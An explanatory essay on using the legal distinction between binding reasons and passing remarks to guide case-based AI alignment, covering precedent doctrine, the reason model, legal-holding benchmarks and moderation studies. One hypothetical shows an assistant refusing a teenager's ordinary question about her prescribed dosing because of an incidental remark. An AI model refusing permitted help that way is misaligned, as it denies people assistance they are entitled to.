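# Ratio decidendi and obiter dicta as a model for case-based AI alignment

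## Binding reasons, passing remarks and alignment by cases

Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries decide new disputes partly by following earlier decisions, but they do not have to follow everything in a judgment. The reasoning on which a decision rests binds later courts. Lawyers call it the *ratio decidendi* (Latin for "the reason for deciding", usually shortened to ratio), though American lawyers usually say "holding". A remark that the decision did not depend on is an *obiter dictum* (plural *dicta*), something said in passing. A later judge may find it persuasive but is free to disregard it.

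Case-based alignment is a family of methods for guiding AI systems with judged examples. Someone presents a situation to a model or a moderator, people decide which response is right, and the record of that decision guides responses to later situations. Lawyers know well the problem this raises, which is that only a few of an example's many details explain why the response was right.

### How a precedent binds

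A precedent is a decided case that a court uses to decide a later one. Eisenberg explains in *Legal Reasoning* that a single appellate decision is law in common-law countries but not in the civil-law countries of continental Europe. A judgment creates a precedent when the court has to settle a disputed question of law. Most judgments do not, because the parties dispute only what happened.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a trustee who wrongly hands trust property to someone who pays nothing for it. The beneficiary sues the recipient, who replies that she acted in good faith and that the trustee had the legal power to transfer it. The court may rule that a person who receives trust property, in breach of trust and without paying, must give it back. Those three circumstances are then the material facts, on which the decision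 depended, and the ruling built from them is the ratio. Judgments rarely label their ratio, so later lawyers have to construct it, and they do not all agree on the tests for doing so.

*Stare decisis* ("to stand by things decided") is the doctrine that courts should follow earlier decisions. It works through a hierarchy of courts. The English Court of Appeal, for example, must follow the country's highest court (the House of Lords until 2009, the Supreme Court since), and most appeal courts must also follow their own earlier decisions. People usually reconsider a past choice if they come to doubt it, but a court must apply even a precedent it believes is mistaken, unless it has the power to overrule it. Overruling a precedent removes its binding force because the earlier court got the law wrong. Lower courts cannot overrule higher ones.

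A later court can either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it, which is milder than overruling it. Suppose that in a later trust case the recipient again paid nothing for the property, but relied on the gift and pledged the property as security for a loan. The court may distinguish the earlier case and let her keep the property because her reliance is a relevant difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two formal limits on distinguishing. The new ruling must keep all the factors of the old ratio while adding to them, and it must still support the result of the old case.

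The usual reason for treating the ratio as binding, but not the dicta, is that the ratio has been tested. Two parties with something to lose argued the point on which the case turned, and the judges knew that their answer would decide who won. Passing remarks are not tested in this way. The American judge Leval warns that courts that make law through dicta risk setting ill-considered precedents, and that a later court that accepts a dictum as binding fails in its duty to confront the question before it. His article opens with a remark by another judge, Henry Friendly, that a judge cannot "transmute dictum into decision by waving a wand". Tyler studied the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that counts more of a judgment as holding than most American courts do. The wider definition made the court more likely to follow its precedent where the status of a statement was in dispute, but it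 also gave judges a reason to overreach.

### A remark that became law

Dicta sometimes become law. The standard English example is *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, decided by the House of Lords in 1963 and reported in 1964. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, had placed orders for a client on terms that made the agency liable for the cost. It asked its bank to find out whether the client was financially sound. The bank asked the client's bank, Heller, which gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The agency relied on the reference and lost £17,000, according to Fitzgerald's *Liability in Negligence for Statement* (1965).

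The trial judge thought Heller careless, but precedent required him to hold that a bank owed no duty of care to someone with whom it had neither a contract nor a fiduciary relationship (one of special trust, such as a trustee's with a beneficiary). The House of Lords also found for Heller, but on different grounds. All the judges relied on the disclaimer, reasoning that a bank that says it accepts no responsibility has not accepted any. They also said that, without a disclaimer, a "special relationship" between adviser and inquirer could create a duty to take care over advice, and they overruled a 1951 Court of Appeal decision to the contrary. They did not agree on what a banker would owe without a disclaimer. Fitzgerald reports that two leaned towards only a duty of honesty, while Lord Reid found the question unusually difficult.

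By the definition above, the wider statements look like dicta, since the agency would have lost with or without them. This is arguable, because a lawyer could answer that the disclaimer mattered only if a duty was possible without it. Campbell's hostile account of the case, *The Curious Incident of the Dog that did Bark in the Night-Time*, suggests that the disclaimer was part of what attracted the judges to the case, because it let them change the law without making this defendant pay under a rule that had not existed when it wrote the reference.

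Later courts treated the statements as settled law but had to work out what they covered. In 1970 the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, took the case of a policyholder who had asked his insurance company whether a related company was a safe investment and lost money on the answer. Its judgment in *The Mutual Life and Citizen's Assurance Company Limited v Clive Raleigh Evatt* (1970) describes *Hedley Byrne* as having "decided" that the duty reached beyond fiduciary relationships. However, the majority refused to read the broad language of the speeches literally. Hedley Byrne's reference had come from a bank acting in the course of its business, so the judges in 1963 had not needed to consider advisers who were not in the business of advising. The majority read their words as covering only advisers who were in that business or had otherwise claimed the same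 skill, and the policyholder lost. Lord Reid and Lord Morris, whose own speeches the majority was interpreting, sat on the panel and dissented, saying they could not read their words that way. By 2018 the UK Supreme Court was describing the *Hedley Byrne* principle as established and still "capable of further development".

So a remark can gain authority through later adoption, but even then its authors do not control its scope. The facts before them still limit what their words can support.

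### What lower courts do with dicta

In practice, American lower courts rarely use the distinction to reject a higher court's statement, although doctrine allows it. Klein and Devins (2013) worked from about 700,000 state and federal cases reported by the legal database Westlaw for 2008 to 2010 in *Dicta, Schmicta*, which they describe as the first systematic study of how these courts use the distinction. Nearly 14,000 of the cases alluded to the difference between holding and dictum. They found only about 220, fewer than one in 3,000 of the total, in which a lower court refused to follow a higher court's statement because it was dictum. The rate was about 1 in 2,000 for federal trial courts and 1 in 4,000 for federal appeals courts and for state courts.

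The overall rate somewhat exaggerates how rarely courts refuse to follow dicta, since most lawsuits involve no dictum that anyone would want to resist. But even among cases that mention the distinction between holding and dicta, courts refuse in only about 1.6 per cent. Lawyers still argue about the distinction, and briefs in the federal appeals courts referred to dicta 8,406 times in the same three years.

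One such argument followed the Supreme Court's 2012 ruling on the Affordable Care Act. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress could not use its power over commerce to make people buy health insurance, but the Court upheld the statute under the power to tax. Some scholars called the commerce passage a holding, because Roberts said he would not otherwise have reached the tax question. Justice Ginsburg thought the passage unnecessary to the outcome. If Klein and Devins are right, the label makes little difference to how lower courts will treat it. They infer that higher courts can settle questions not before them and expect lower courts to obey. In *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?*, a follow-up covering eighty years of citations, they report that trial courts now rarely distinguish, limit or criticise higher precedent either. This matters to anyone borrowing the distinction from law, because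 American lower courts seldom use it to set aside what higher courts say.

### Three ways of telling a model how to behave

Developers have three main kinds of material for telling a language model what they want from it. The most familiar is preference feedback. People, or another model, compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and training then pushes the model towards responses of the preferred kind. The record shows which response was preferred but usually not why, like the outcome of a court case without the judge's reasons.

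In AI alignment, a constitution is a written set of principles that developers use to train or guide a model. Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes matters.

The remaining kind of material is the judged case, a situation recorded with a decision on the right response. Researchers at the University of Washington have proposed collecting such cases in repositories and consulting them as precedents. Judged cases can be used alone or to supplement a constitution.

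The argument for adding cases begins with the vagueness of general words. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, takes it from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whose best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars. Bicycles, pushchairs, an ambulance responding to a heart attack and a military truck mounted as a memorial are harder, and each definition added to settle them introduces new words that are also vague. Hart held that a word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra in which the interpreter must use discretion. Each decision in the penumbra then becomes a fixed point for the next dispute, and with enough of them people can predict how the rule applies. Caputo points out that a principle such as "good for humanity" is far vaguer than "vehicle", and that if a model is trained on it, the interpretation depends on what the model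 absorbed from earlier training data.

Another argument for aligning AI by cases is that people who disagree about principles can still agree on cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. The same might hold when people judge an AI's answers. A religious conservative and a secular liberal may never agree on what "fairness" means but may still approve the same answer to a question about dividing an inheritance. Caputo contrasts this with Anthropic's earlier experiment, in which members of the public chose principles for a constitution by majority vote and sizeable minorities lost. He suggests that a language model could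 generate concrete applications of a principle for people to accept or reject, though he had not tested the idea.

Caputo reads Sunstein as holding that law consists of analogies between concrete cases and has little need of general principles. Eisenberg flatly disagrees. He took three volumes of American state law reports at random, read all eighty-four common-law cases in them, and found only three that reasoned by analogy. In the rest, he argues, courts didn't need analogy because they could apply a rule that a precedent had already established. His sample is small and the count depends on his own classification, but if he is even roughly right, what later courts take from a precedent is mostly its ratio, which a store of outcomes without reasons would lack. Sunstein's agreements can still include a ratio, because the people in them share a narrow explanation, which can serve as one.

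### Reading a judged case as a precedent

Suppose a user writes that her father has started taking a common heart drug and asks whether he can drink grapefruit juice with it. Reviewers approve a response that describes the interaction and suggests calling the pharmacist. They record that they approved it because the warning is printed in the drug's leaflet and knowing it protects the patient. The response also remarks in passing that an assistant should never discuss doses with teenagers.

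In legal terms, the query supplies the facts and the approved response is the outcome. The ratio is the feature that justified the response, a published warning that protects the patient. The father, the juice, and the length and tone of the reply are incidental. The sentence about teenagers comes closest to an obiter dictum, since no teenager had asked anything. If a seventeen-year-old later asks how often to take the tablets her doctor prescribed, a system that treats the whole example as binding will refuse her on a point the reviewers never considered, while a system that follows only the ratio will probably help. If someone asks how many of the tablets would kill a person, the second system can distinguish the earlier case, because giving that number would protect no patient.

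This mapping is an inference from legal doctrine. The main papers on case-based alignment borrow precedent, stare decisis and distinguishing from law, but they do not build on the distinction between ratio and dictum. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) draws the nearest parallel, a looser one that treats training data as precedent and a model's output as "a kind of holding". That comparison covers every output, but an ordinary output governs no later case unless someone stores and reuses it.

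Lawyers typically think of the holding as the rule a case supplies and of the facts as an example of that rule, but Caputo also warns that the distinction "turns out not to be such a simple one to draw". In the grapefruit case, one reviewer might treat the printed warning as a fact of that particular query, while another might treat it as the test for every later question about medicines.

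## How to find the reason that binds

The reviewers agree on the outcome of the grapefruit case but disagree about what rule it establishes. Lawyers have written tests to settle this kind of disagreement since the 1890s.

### Reversing the proposition

Eugene Wambaugh, a Harvard law professor, gave students the best-known early test. The reader writes down the proposition of law that a case seems to support, inserts a word that reverses its meaning, and asks whether the court could still have reached the same decision. If it could, the proposition is not the ratio.

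The test works well on the grapefruit case. The reviewers could still have approved the advice about the juice if the remark that an assistant should never discuss doses with teenagers were reversed, so the remark is a dictum. They would have had to reject the response if they had held that an assistant may not pass on a published warning that protects the patient, so the proposition that it may is the ratio.

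Courts in most jurisdictions use a similar test. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) calls it the "necessity model", under which a court's statement is a holding only if the outcome required it. This fits the view that courts exist mainly to resolve disputes and make law only as a by-product. But lawyers disagree about what "necessary" means, and Wambaugh's version has a well-known gap.

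Suppose the reviewers approved the response for two independent reasons, that the warning was already public and that it protected the patient. If either reason is reversed, the other still supports the approval. By Wambaugh's test neither is the ratio, so the case binds nobody, even though it has more support than a case with a single reason. English law avoids this result. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), Mr Justice Devlin said that if a judge gives two reasons for a decision, both bind. He added that a judge may offer an extra reason only as guidance, without wanting it to have full authority, and that later judges have to work out which the judge intended.

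This gives the first judge a lot of freedom. The Law Project's *Ratio Decidendi and Obiter Dictum* quotes a warning from Cross and Harris, who wrote a standard English textbook on precedent. Such a judge could state twenty propositions, say that the decision rests on all of them, and so create twenty legal rules. Reviewers who write down reasons for an AI system to follow would have the same power.

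### The facts the judge treated as material

The jurist Arthur Goodhart proposed a different method in 1930. He did not trust the rule that a judge announces. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law*, an article in the *Canadian Bar Review*, examines four reasons for this distrust. The opinion may contain no rule, the rule may be too wide or too narrow, and several judges hearing an appeal may state unrelated rules.

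Under Goodhart's method, a reader sets aside the rule the judge announced and lists the facts the judge treated as material. The ratio is the outcome on those facts, and it binds a later court that finds the same material facts. Goodhart wrote, "It is by his choice of the material facts that the judge creates law". *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* (2018), an essay named after his article, argues against this claim.

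When a court decides a case without giving an opinion, Goodhart would count every fact in the record as material unless it was plainly irrelevant, which makes the principle of the case much narrower. On his approach, each comparison in preference feedback would likewise govern little beyond its own facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that lawyers generally do identify the ratio with the court's ruling. It also doubts that anyone can determine which facts are material without relying on the court's own description of them. In the trust case, the recipient paid nothing for the property. The material fact might be that she paid nothing at all, in which case a token payment would have changed the result. Or it might be that she paid less than a reasonable price, or less than the beneficiary would have accepted. All these descriptions are true of her, and each would produce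 a different rule.

Lücke, a legal scholar, considers Goodhart's theory the best explanation of the ratio so far, but finds both "material" and "facts" ambiguous. Lücke takes "material" to mean important for justifying the decision, and "facts" to mean the actual events of the precedent rather than classes of events. On this reading, later courts should compare new events with those of the precedent by analogy instead of deducing an answer from a class. This makes the theory more realistic, but a court comparing two sets of events still has to decide how broadly to describe them.

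### A snail in a bottle

The Australian legal philosopher Julius Stone made this problem famous, using the best-known case in the English law of negligence, *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson* (1932). Lord Buckmaster set out the facts in the House of Lords. In August 1928, May Donoghue drank ginger beer that a friend had bought for her from a retailer. The bottle contained the decomposed remains of a snail, which nobody could have detected until most of the drink was gone. She said it made her ill, and sued the manufacturer, with whom she had no contract. By three votes to two, with Lord Buckmaster dissenting, the judges held that a manufacturer in that position owed her a duty to take care.

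Stone pointed out that each of these facts has many true descriptions. The snail was also a contaminant, the ginger beer was also a product, and Stevenson was both a manufacturer and a person whose carelessness could harm others. Even two descriptions of each fact give eight possible rules, all of which fit the facts and the result. The narrowest would require manufacturers of ginger beer to keep snails out of it. The widest would make anyone who carelessly lets a product become contaminated liable to the person it harms. Goodhart's test gives no way to choose among these rules, because "snail" and "contaminant" describe the same material fact.

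The choice mattered within four years. In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936), a man had developed dermatitis from woollen underwear that still contained chemicals from its manufacture. Although the case involved neither a snail nor a drink, the Privy Council applied the 1932 decision and held the manufacturer liable.

A court's reasoning usually supports one level of generality over the others, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that it sometimes leaves the level unclear. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, Lord Atkin, in the majority, offered two. He stated a rule for manufacturers whose goods reach the consumer with no reasonable chance of inspection on the way. He also said, much more broadly, that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone they ought to have in mind because their acts affect that person so closely. Mrs Donoghue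 needed only the rule about manufacturers, but the case began a gradual shift from many duties for particular situations to a general duty of care. Later courts therefore did much to decide how far the case reached, as they did with *Hedley Byrne*.

The reviewers' phrase "published warning" could likewise mean the drug's own leaflet, any official document, or anything on a reputable website.

### Ranking the reasons

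The philosopher John Horty's reason model is a formal account of precedent in which the recorded reason determines how widely a case binds later courts. Rigoni (2021), in *AA-RM Wrestling*, explains it with a contract case. A seller agrees orally to supply fifty widgets for $50, takes the money and delivers nothing. The price of parts has since risen so much that making the widgets would cost $10,000. The court enforces the agreement. The oral agreement is a factor for the buyer and the hardship is a factor for the seller, so the decision shows that the agreement outweighs the hardship.

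A case in this model has four parts: the factors for one side, the factors for the other, the outcome, and a rule. The rule treats one or more of the winning side's factors as sufficient for the outcome. Later courts must treat the factors in the rule as outweighing all the opposing factors in that case, taken together. They may depart from the rule only when the new case contains a set of opposing factors that the earlier court did not weigh. For instance, if a legislature had banned widgets between the agreement and the trial, the court could distinguish the earlier case and refuse to enforce the contract.

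A small constructed example shows how much the recorded reason matters. Suppose a medical assistant has to choose between giving a specific answer and referring the user to a professional, and that reviewers look for four factors:

- p1: a published leaflet answers the question (favours a specific answer).
- p2: knowing the answer protects the patient (favours a specific answer).
- d1: the user is asking on someone else's behalf (favours referral).
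- d2: the patient has another illness that could change the answer (favours referral).

Each factor is either present or absent, which gives 16 possible situations. The grapefruit query has p1, p2 and d1, and the reviewers decided that the assistant should answer. The reason they recorded determines how many of the 16 situations that decision binds.

| Recorded reason | Situations in which the assistant must answer | Number |
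|---|---|---|
| None, only the outcome | p1 and p2 present, d2 absent | 2 |
| p1 and p2 together | p1 and p2 present, d2 absent | 2 |
| p2 alone | p2 present, d2 absent | 4 |
| p1 alone | p1 present, d2 absent | 4 |
| p1 and p2, each sufficient by itself | p1 or p2 or both present, d2 absent | 6 |

If reviewers record only the outcome, nobody can tell which factor decided the case. The case then binds only situations where the reasons for answering are at least as strong as in the original, namely the original itself and the same situation without d1. If they record p2 alone, they have also decided that protecting the patient outweighs d1 even without a leaflet, so the case binds situations without p1. The last row covers a case with two independent grounds, where Wambaugh's test fails. Later versions of the reason model allow for such cases by letting one case supply several rules.

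Suppose a man asks how far apart his mother should take two herbal supplements. The answer would protect her, but no leaflet gives it, so the factors are p2 and d1. The assistant has to give a specific answer if the reviewers recorded p2 alone, but it is free to refer him to a pharmacist if they recorded p1 alone or only the outcome. A reviewer who wrote only "it protects the patient" may not have meant to commit the assistant to answering questions that no published source covers.

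Later decisions add to the ranking. If a father in another query also has kidney disease (d2), all four factors are present. The reviewers may choose referral, because they did not weigh d2 in the first case. If they record d2 as their reason, they rank it above p1 and p2 together, which settles all eight situations in which d2 is present. If p2 was the recorded reason in the first case, the two decisions together settle 12 of the 16 situations, compared with six if the reviewers had recorded only outcomes.

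Under the reason model, the ratio allows a case to govern situations that support the same outcome less strongly than its own facts did. Rigoni describes the ratio as a default rule that holds unless a new opposing reason appears, and thinks other legal rules in a judgment can arguably work the same way. A reader who goes by outcomes alone doesn't need a ratio, and so has no reason to separate it from dicta.

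However, the model applies only once somebody has turned a case into factors, and Rigoni notes that it does not specify how to do this. Stone's problem therefore recurs in the wording of the factors. If p1 were "reliable information answers the question", the grapefruit case would apply much more widely than it does with "a published leaflet".

### Rules, reasons or analogies

Legal philosophers disagree about whether precedents work by ranking reasons. One of them, Larry Alexander, holds that a precedent lays down a rule, which later courts must apply wherever it fits unless they have the power to overrule it. People can predict decisions more easily under such a rule because courts treat a whole class of cases alike. This view also gives the ratio a clear meaning, since the ratio is simply the rule.

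Courts at every level may distinguish a precedent, even when the new case clearly falls within a higher court's ratio. This is a problem for the view that a ratio is a binding rule, because it is hard to see why a lower court should be free to narrow such a rule. Some defenders of the view reply that courts may draw only the distinctions that the earlier court would have drawn, while others propose a presumption against distinguishing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts observe neither restriction.

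Grant Lamond, whose work Horty builds on, argues that a precedent settles the balance of reasons in one case, and that later courts must treat that balance as correct. On this view, a later court can distinguish the precedent by citing a new factor, because a new factor can change the balance. It can't distinguish the precedent by citing a factor that was already present, since that would imply that the earlier court got the answer wrong.

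This view works less well when a judge thinks the precedent was mistaken, because the judge could then use almost any factual difference as an excuse to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the difference must make the argument against the earlier result stronger than it was on the earlier facts alone. If the first trust case concerned jewellery and the next concerns land, the judge must explain why land deserves different treatment. Alexander doubts that such comparisons are generally possible.

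In practice, these two views may differ less than they seem to. Horty proved that the reason model allows the same decisions as a system in which courts may narrow rules within the two formal limits on distinguishing. His proof does not cover Alexander's stricter version, which does not allow courts to narrow rules at all.

Katharina Stevens's account relies on analogy. The earlier opinion establishes which aspects of the case were relevant, and the ratio consists of those it presents as most relevant. A later judge matches the two cases aspect by aspect. The precedent binds if every aspect of the ratio has a counterpart in the new case and no legally relevant difference remains. The judge's description of each case depends partly on the other case, so neither description is fixed beforehand.

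Similarity alone is a poor guide, as Rigoni shows with an example. A court lets a minor who looks like an adult escape a contract, although the other party never asked his age. A second minor looks young, so his case resembles the precedent less, but it is stronger because his appearance doesn't count against him. Stevens deals with this by letting a court distinguish a precedent only on a difference that opposes the earlier outcome, which makes her aspects work much like Horty's factors.

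Her account also makes the distinction between the ratio and the rest of the opinion less sharp, because a later judge cannot dismiss as irrelevant anything the opinion treated as relevant, even if it falls outside the ratio. She does not claim to describe how judges actually reach their decisions, so Eisenberg's finding that courts rarely reason by analogy need not count against her.

Rigoni concludes that the better model depends on what a theorist wants from it and which assumptions about law they accept. The reason model has a practical advantage for someone recording judged cases, because it specifies that the record should contain the factors on both sides and the reason that prevailed. Anyone can then work out which later situations the case binds. But under both models, a trained reader still has to extract the ratio.

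### How well language models identify holdings

A language model that follows precedents by their ratio would have to extract the ratio itself, unless people had already done so. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) list telling ratio from obiter among the main challenges for AI in judicial decision-making, but they discuss the problem without testing any models on it.

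Researchers have tested an easier skill using CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions made from American judgments. When a court cites an earlier case, it often adds a short statement of that case's holding in brackets. CaseHOLD removes the statement and shows the model the surrounding passage with five possible replacements. One is what the court wrote, and the others are similarly worded holdings from citations of other cases.

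Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, gave all 5,314 test questions to eight general-purpose models without special training. The best, GPT-4o, scored a macro F1 of 0.744 out of 1. This measure combines how often a model is right when it picks an answer with how often it picks that answer when it is correct. Larger models did better than smaller ones in every family tested. In an earlier study, models trained specifically on legal text scored between 0.717 and 0.770.

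To check whether models were simply remembering the judgments from their training data, Arvin replaced the case names and citations with invented ones. GPT-4o's score fell only slightly, to 0.728, which suggests that it was mostly working from the passage. When all eight models chose the same option, they were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent on questions where they gave three different answers.

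Scores have risen since then. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested ten models on the same questions in October 2026, and the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose correctly 88.2 per cent of the time. To test what happens when the right holding is not on the list, Demir also replaced it with a similar holding from another case in 1,670 questions and gave every question a sixth option, that none of the holdings applied.

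The six models that generate text still chose a holding in 38 to 86 per cent of the questions with no correct holding. Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30 per cent of these questions, but it also rejected the right holding in 26 per cent of the questions that contained one. Accepting Gemini's answer only when another decision model agreed with it cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of all questions. However, 12.7 per cent of questions then went to a person for review even though the right holding was available, up from 3 per cent. Demir ran the text-generating models at their lowest reasoning settings, and most were small, cheap versions, so stronger models may well do better.

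A model that consults judged cases will face the same situation whenever none of its precedents fits a new query. But even a perfect score on these questions would leave most of this section's problems unsolved. The questions don't include the earlier judgment, only how a later court used it. The answer options already fix the level of generality, and the wrong ones are holdings of other cases, so the model never has to separate a ratio from the dicta around it. Neither Arvin nor Demir asked a model to read a judgment and write the holding, a task closer to what Goodhart and Stone were arguing about.

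## Building a case repository and deciding new cases from it

Researchers who build case-based systems for AI have mostly skipped writing holdings. They collect situations, each with an outcome, and leave a person or a model to decide which situations are relevant to a new query.

### From one question to a set of cases

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) designed a process for collecting such cases and tried most of it on requests for legal advice. The process started with 33 "seed cases", which are questions someone might ask a chatbot. Many came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum, and the rest from legal case studies and case law. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users across the United States asks what its legal strategy should include. The games are free, but the company sells in-game extras, runs advertisements, and collects and sells users'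 data, as its terms of service disclose.

In August 2023 the team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly lawyers from the United States and Britain. The experts considered the seed cases alongside five kinds of response, which the team had taken from the habits of OpenAI's models. For the mobile game company, these were:

- a warning that the question may violate the chatbot's content policy
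- a refusal that recommends a professional
- general advice, such as to write clear terms of service and a privacy policy
- a specific answer that names laws that may apply, such as California's Consumer Privacy Act
- a follow-up question, such as whether the game is mainly for children.

A response counted as appropriate if the expert had no concerns about showing it to the person who asked the question. The experts then discussed which features of the query their answer depended on. For the mobile game company, they named the states where it operates, whether its advertisers also collect data, whether any users are minors, what kind of data it collects, and the wording of its terms of service. Feng and colleagues call these features dimensions, and on a later poster they count 28 across the workshops. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), the full account of the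 workshops, reports that the experts also worried about confidentiality, liability and AI systems practising law without a licence.

A dimension contains less information than a factor in the reason model, because it doesn't favour either outcome. The experts agreed that the presence of minors matters, but the list does not record whether it makes a specific answer more or less appropriate.

The team then had GPT-4 write new cases by varying one dimension of a seed case. The prompt contained the original question, the dimension and the number of variants wanted. According to the project's website at the University of Washington, the prompt also included remarks by the experts, so that the model could work out which values the dimension might take. When the dimension was the advertisers' data collection, GPT-4 wrote three versions of the owner's question. The advertisers collect no data in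 the first, collect data but keep it to themselves in the second, and share it with the company in the third.

Law teachers do something similar when they change one fact in a case and ask whether the result would change. If people approved a specific answer to the first version but not to the third, the advertisers' conduct would probably be a material fact. Feng and colleagues do not draw this parallel. GPT-4 also narrowed the owner's question from legal strategy in general to privacy law, advertising rules and users' consent in all three variants. The variants can still be compared with each other, but a difference between a variant and the original might come from the narrower question.

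In the last step, members of the public see a question with the five responses. They rate each response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also correct variants that make no sense. Feng and colleagues note that a question makes a weak precedent if it lacks key details or if people have no firm view on the answer.

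A finished entry for the mobile game company would therefore contain the owner's question, five responses and their ratings, but not the raters' reasons. The team published the process without any ratings and without testing whether a repository improves a model's answers. The team promises pilot results on the project's website but has posted none there.

In a talk recorded in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), Feng suggested several uses for a repository. A model could look up similar cases before it answers, developers could train a model on them, and people could use them to write and test policies. A family doctor in the audience asked whether the people who select the cases might introduce their own biases. Caputo makes a related criticism of letting experts choose the dimensions.

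### Deciding by the nearest cases

Two members of the same team, Chen and Zhang (2025), have tested the first of these uses. Their paper, *Case Law Grounding*, describes a method (CLG) that decides a new case by looking up past ones. Their interface shows a Reddit comment that a moderator has to keep or remove. The comment invites people to join a chat group for a Roblox game.

CLG first retrieves the 15 past comments nearest in meaning, using a text embedding, which turns each comment into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. A person or a language model then reads each of the 15, together with the moderators' decision on it, and marks whether it applies to the new comment. Chen and Zhang compare this to a court adopting or distinguishing a precedent. A program then takes the most common decision among the cases marked as applying. If five apply and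 moderators removed three of them, the new comment is removed too. If the vote is tied, the program follows the nearest of the tied cases.

When the reviewer finds that none of the 15 past cases applies, CLG treats them as tied with no votes each, so the nearest one decides the new case even though the reviewer rejected it. A court that distinguishes every precedent has to decide the case afresh, but CLG always produces an answer from past cases.

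Chen and Zhang compared CLG with written rules on two tasks. In one, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and a decision was accurate if it matched what the moderators had done. In the other, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the right answer was the average rating by people with similar experience of toxic posts, rounded to a whole number. The rules were each community's published guidelines or, for toxicity, the instructions given to the original raters. The 95 participants were 35 Reddit users and 60 people from a paid survey site. GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks.

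After marking which cases applied, people who used the cases also gave their own final decision, which could depart from those cases. This let Chen and Zhang compare binding cases with cases that served only as examples. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with written rules.

| Group | People, cases binding | GPT-4 Turbo, cases binding | People, free to decide otherwise |
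|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 | No significant change |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts and been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 | No significant change |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 | No significant change |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 | No significant change |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) | +20.0 |

Binding cases significantly improved accuracy in four of the five groups, for both people and the model. In those four groups, people who saw the same cases but decided for themselves did not do significantly better than people with rules. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, where users judge each other's personal conflicts, people improved significantly only when they saw the cases but were free to decide. Chen and Zhang suspect that cases helped less in this community because its moderators are lenient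 even when a comment is doubtful.

These samples are small. Each participant judged ten comments or posts, and Chen and Zhang aimed for three participants per set of ten. The r/Coronavirus result comes from a single set, so its 23.3-point gain amounts to about seven judgements out of thirty. Chen and Zhang compared binding cases and non-binding cases with the rules, but report no direct test between the two, so the evidence that binding itself helped is weaker than it appears from the table. They did not try non-binding cases with GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, because they could not fit all the cases into one prompt.

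The way accuracy was measured probably also favours binding. On Reddit, accuracy meant agreement with past moderators, so a method that copies those moderators' other decisions has an advantage over a participant who thinks the moderators were too strict. The results show that CLG reproduces a community's decisions better than its written rules do, but not that those decisions were right.

### What binds when nobody records a reason

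"Binding" has a narrower meaning in CLG than in law. The reviewer chooses which cases apply, and their outcomes determine the result, but no single case binds because the others can outvote it. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that when precedents conflict, a court would reason further instead of counting them.

CLG also has no ratio. Suppose moderators once removed a comment that advertised a paid chat group. They may have objected to the advertising, the request for money, or the comment being off topic. The record contains only "remove", so a reviewer who now sees an invitation to a free group has to guess which reason mattered. The model's instructions give it little help, because they define a relevant decision as one where the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment", which is likely to be true of anything the search retrieves. Rigoni's example of the two minors showed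 that the more similar case is not always the stronger one.

Chen and Zhang deliberately left out reasons because writing an argument for every case takes a lot of work. They expect the list of selected cases to make decisions easier to audit, but an auditor can see only which cases a reviewer chose, not why. The reviewer also sees each past outcome before deciding whether the case applies, and so could pick the cases that lead to a preferred result. A judge who wants to avoid a precedent at least has to publicly identify a relevant difference between the cases.

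### Later tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Chen and Zhang's experiment exactly, but two studies from late 2026 test parts of it. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) used far more cases than Chen and Zhang did. It tested two decision models, Laya and Jev, the latter of which also appeared in Demir's study of holdings. The models had to decide whether a comment broke a rule and, if so, which one. They received the full list of rules, either alone or with the five most similar past decisions.

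Adding past decisions raised Jev's accuracy from 52.7 to 65.1 per cent on 6,371 pairs of comments from six large Reddit communities, and from 48.4 to 53.6 per cent on a test set from a wider range of communities. On Facebook's hate-speech policy, which has 41 categories, Jev's accuracy rose from 29.4 to 51.6 per cent. Laya's accuracy fell by 1.4 points on the first test and rose by 1.4 on the second. On the Facebook test it rose by about nine points, but only to 15.5 per cent. So cases can add a lot to written rules, but the benefit depends heavily on the model.

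Jev scored even higher on both Reddit tests when it was given past decisions without the rules. The comparison is unfair because Jev then had to choose only among the rules broken in the retrieved cases and "no rules broken". On the wider test, it identified the right rule for only 26.5 per cent of the comments that broke one, and most of its accuracy came from correctly recognising comments that broke no rule.

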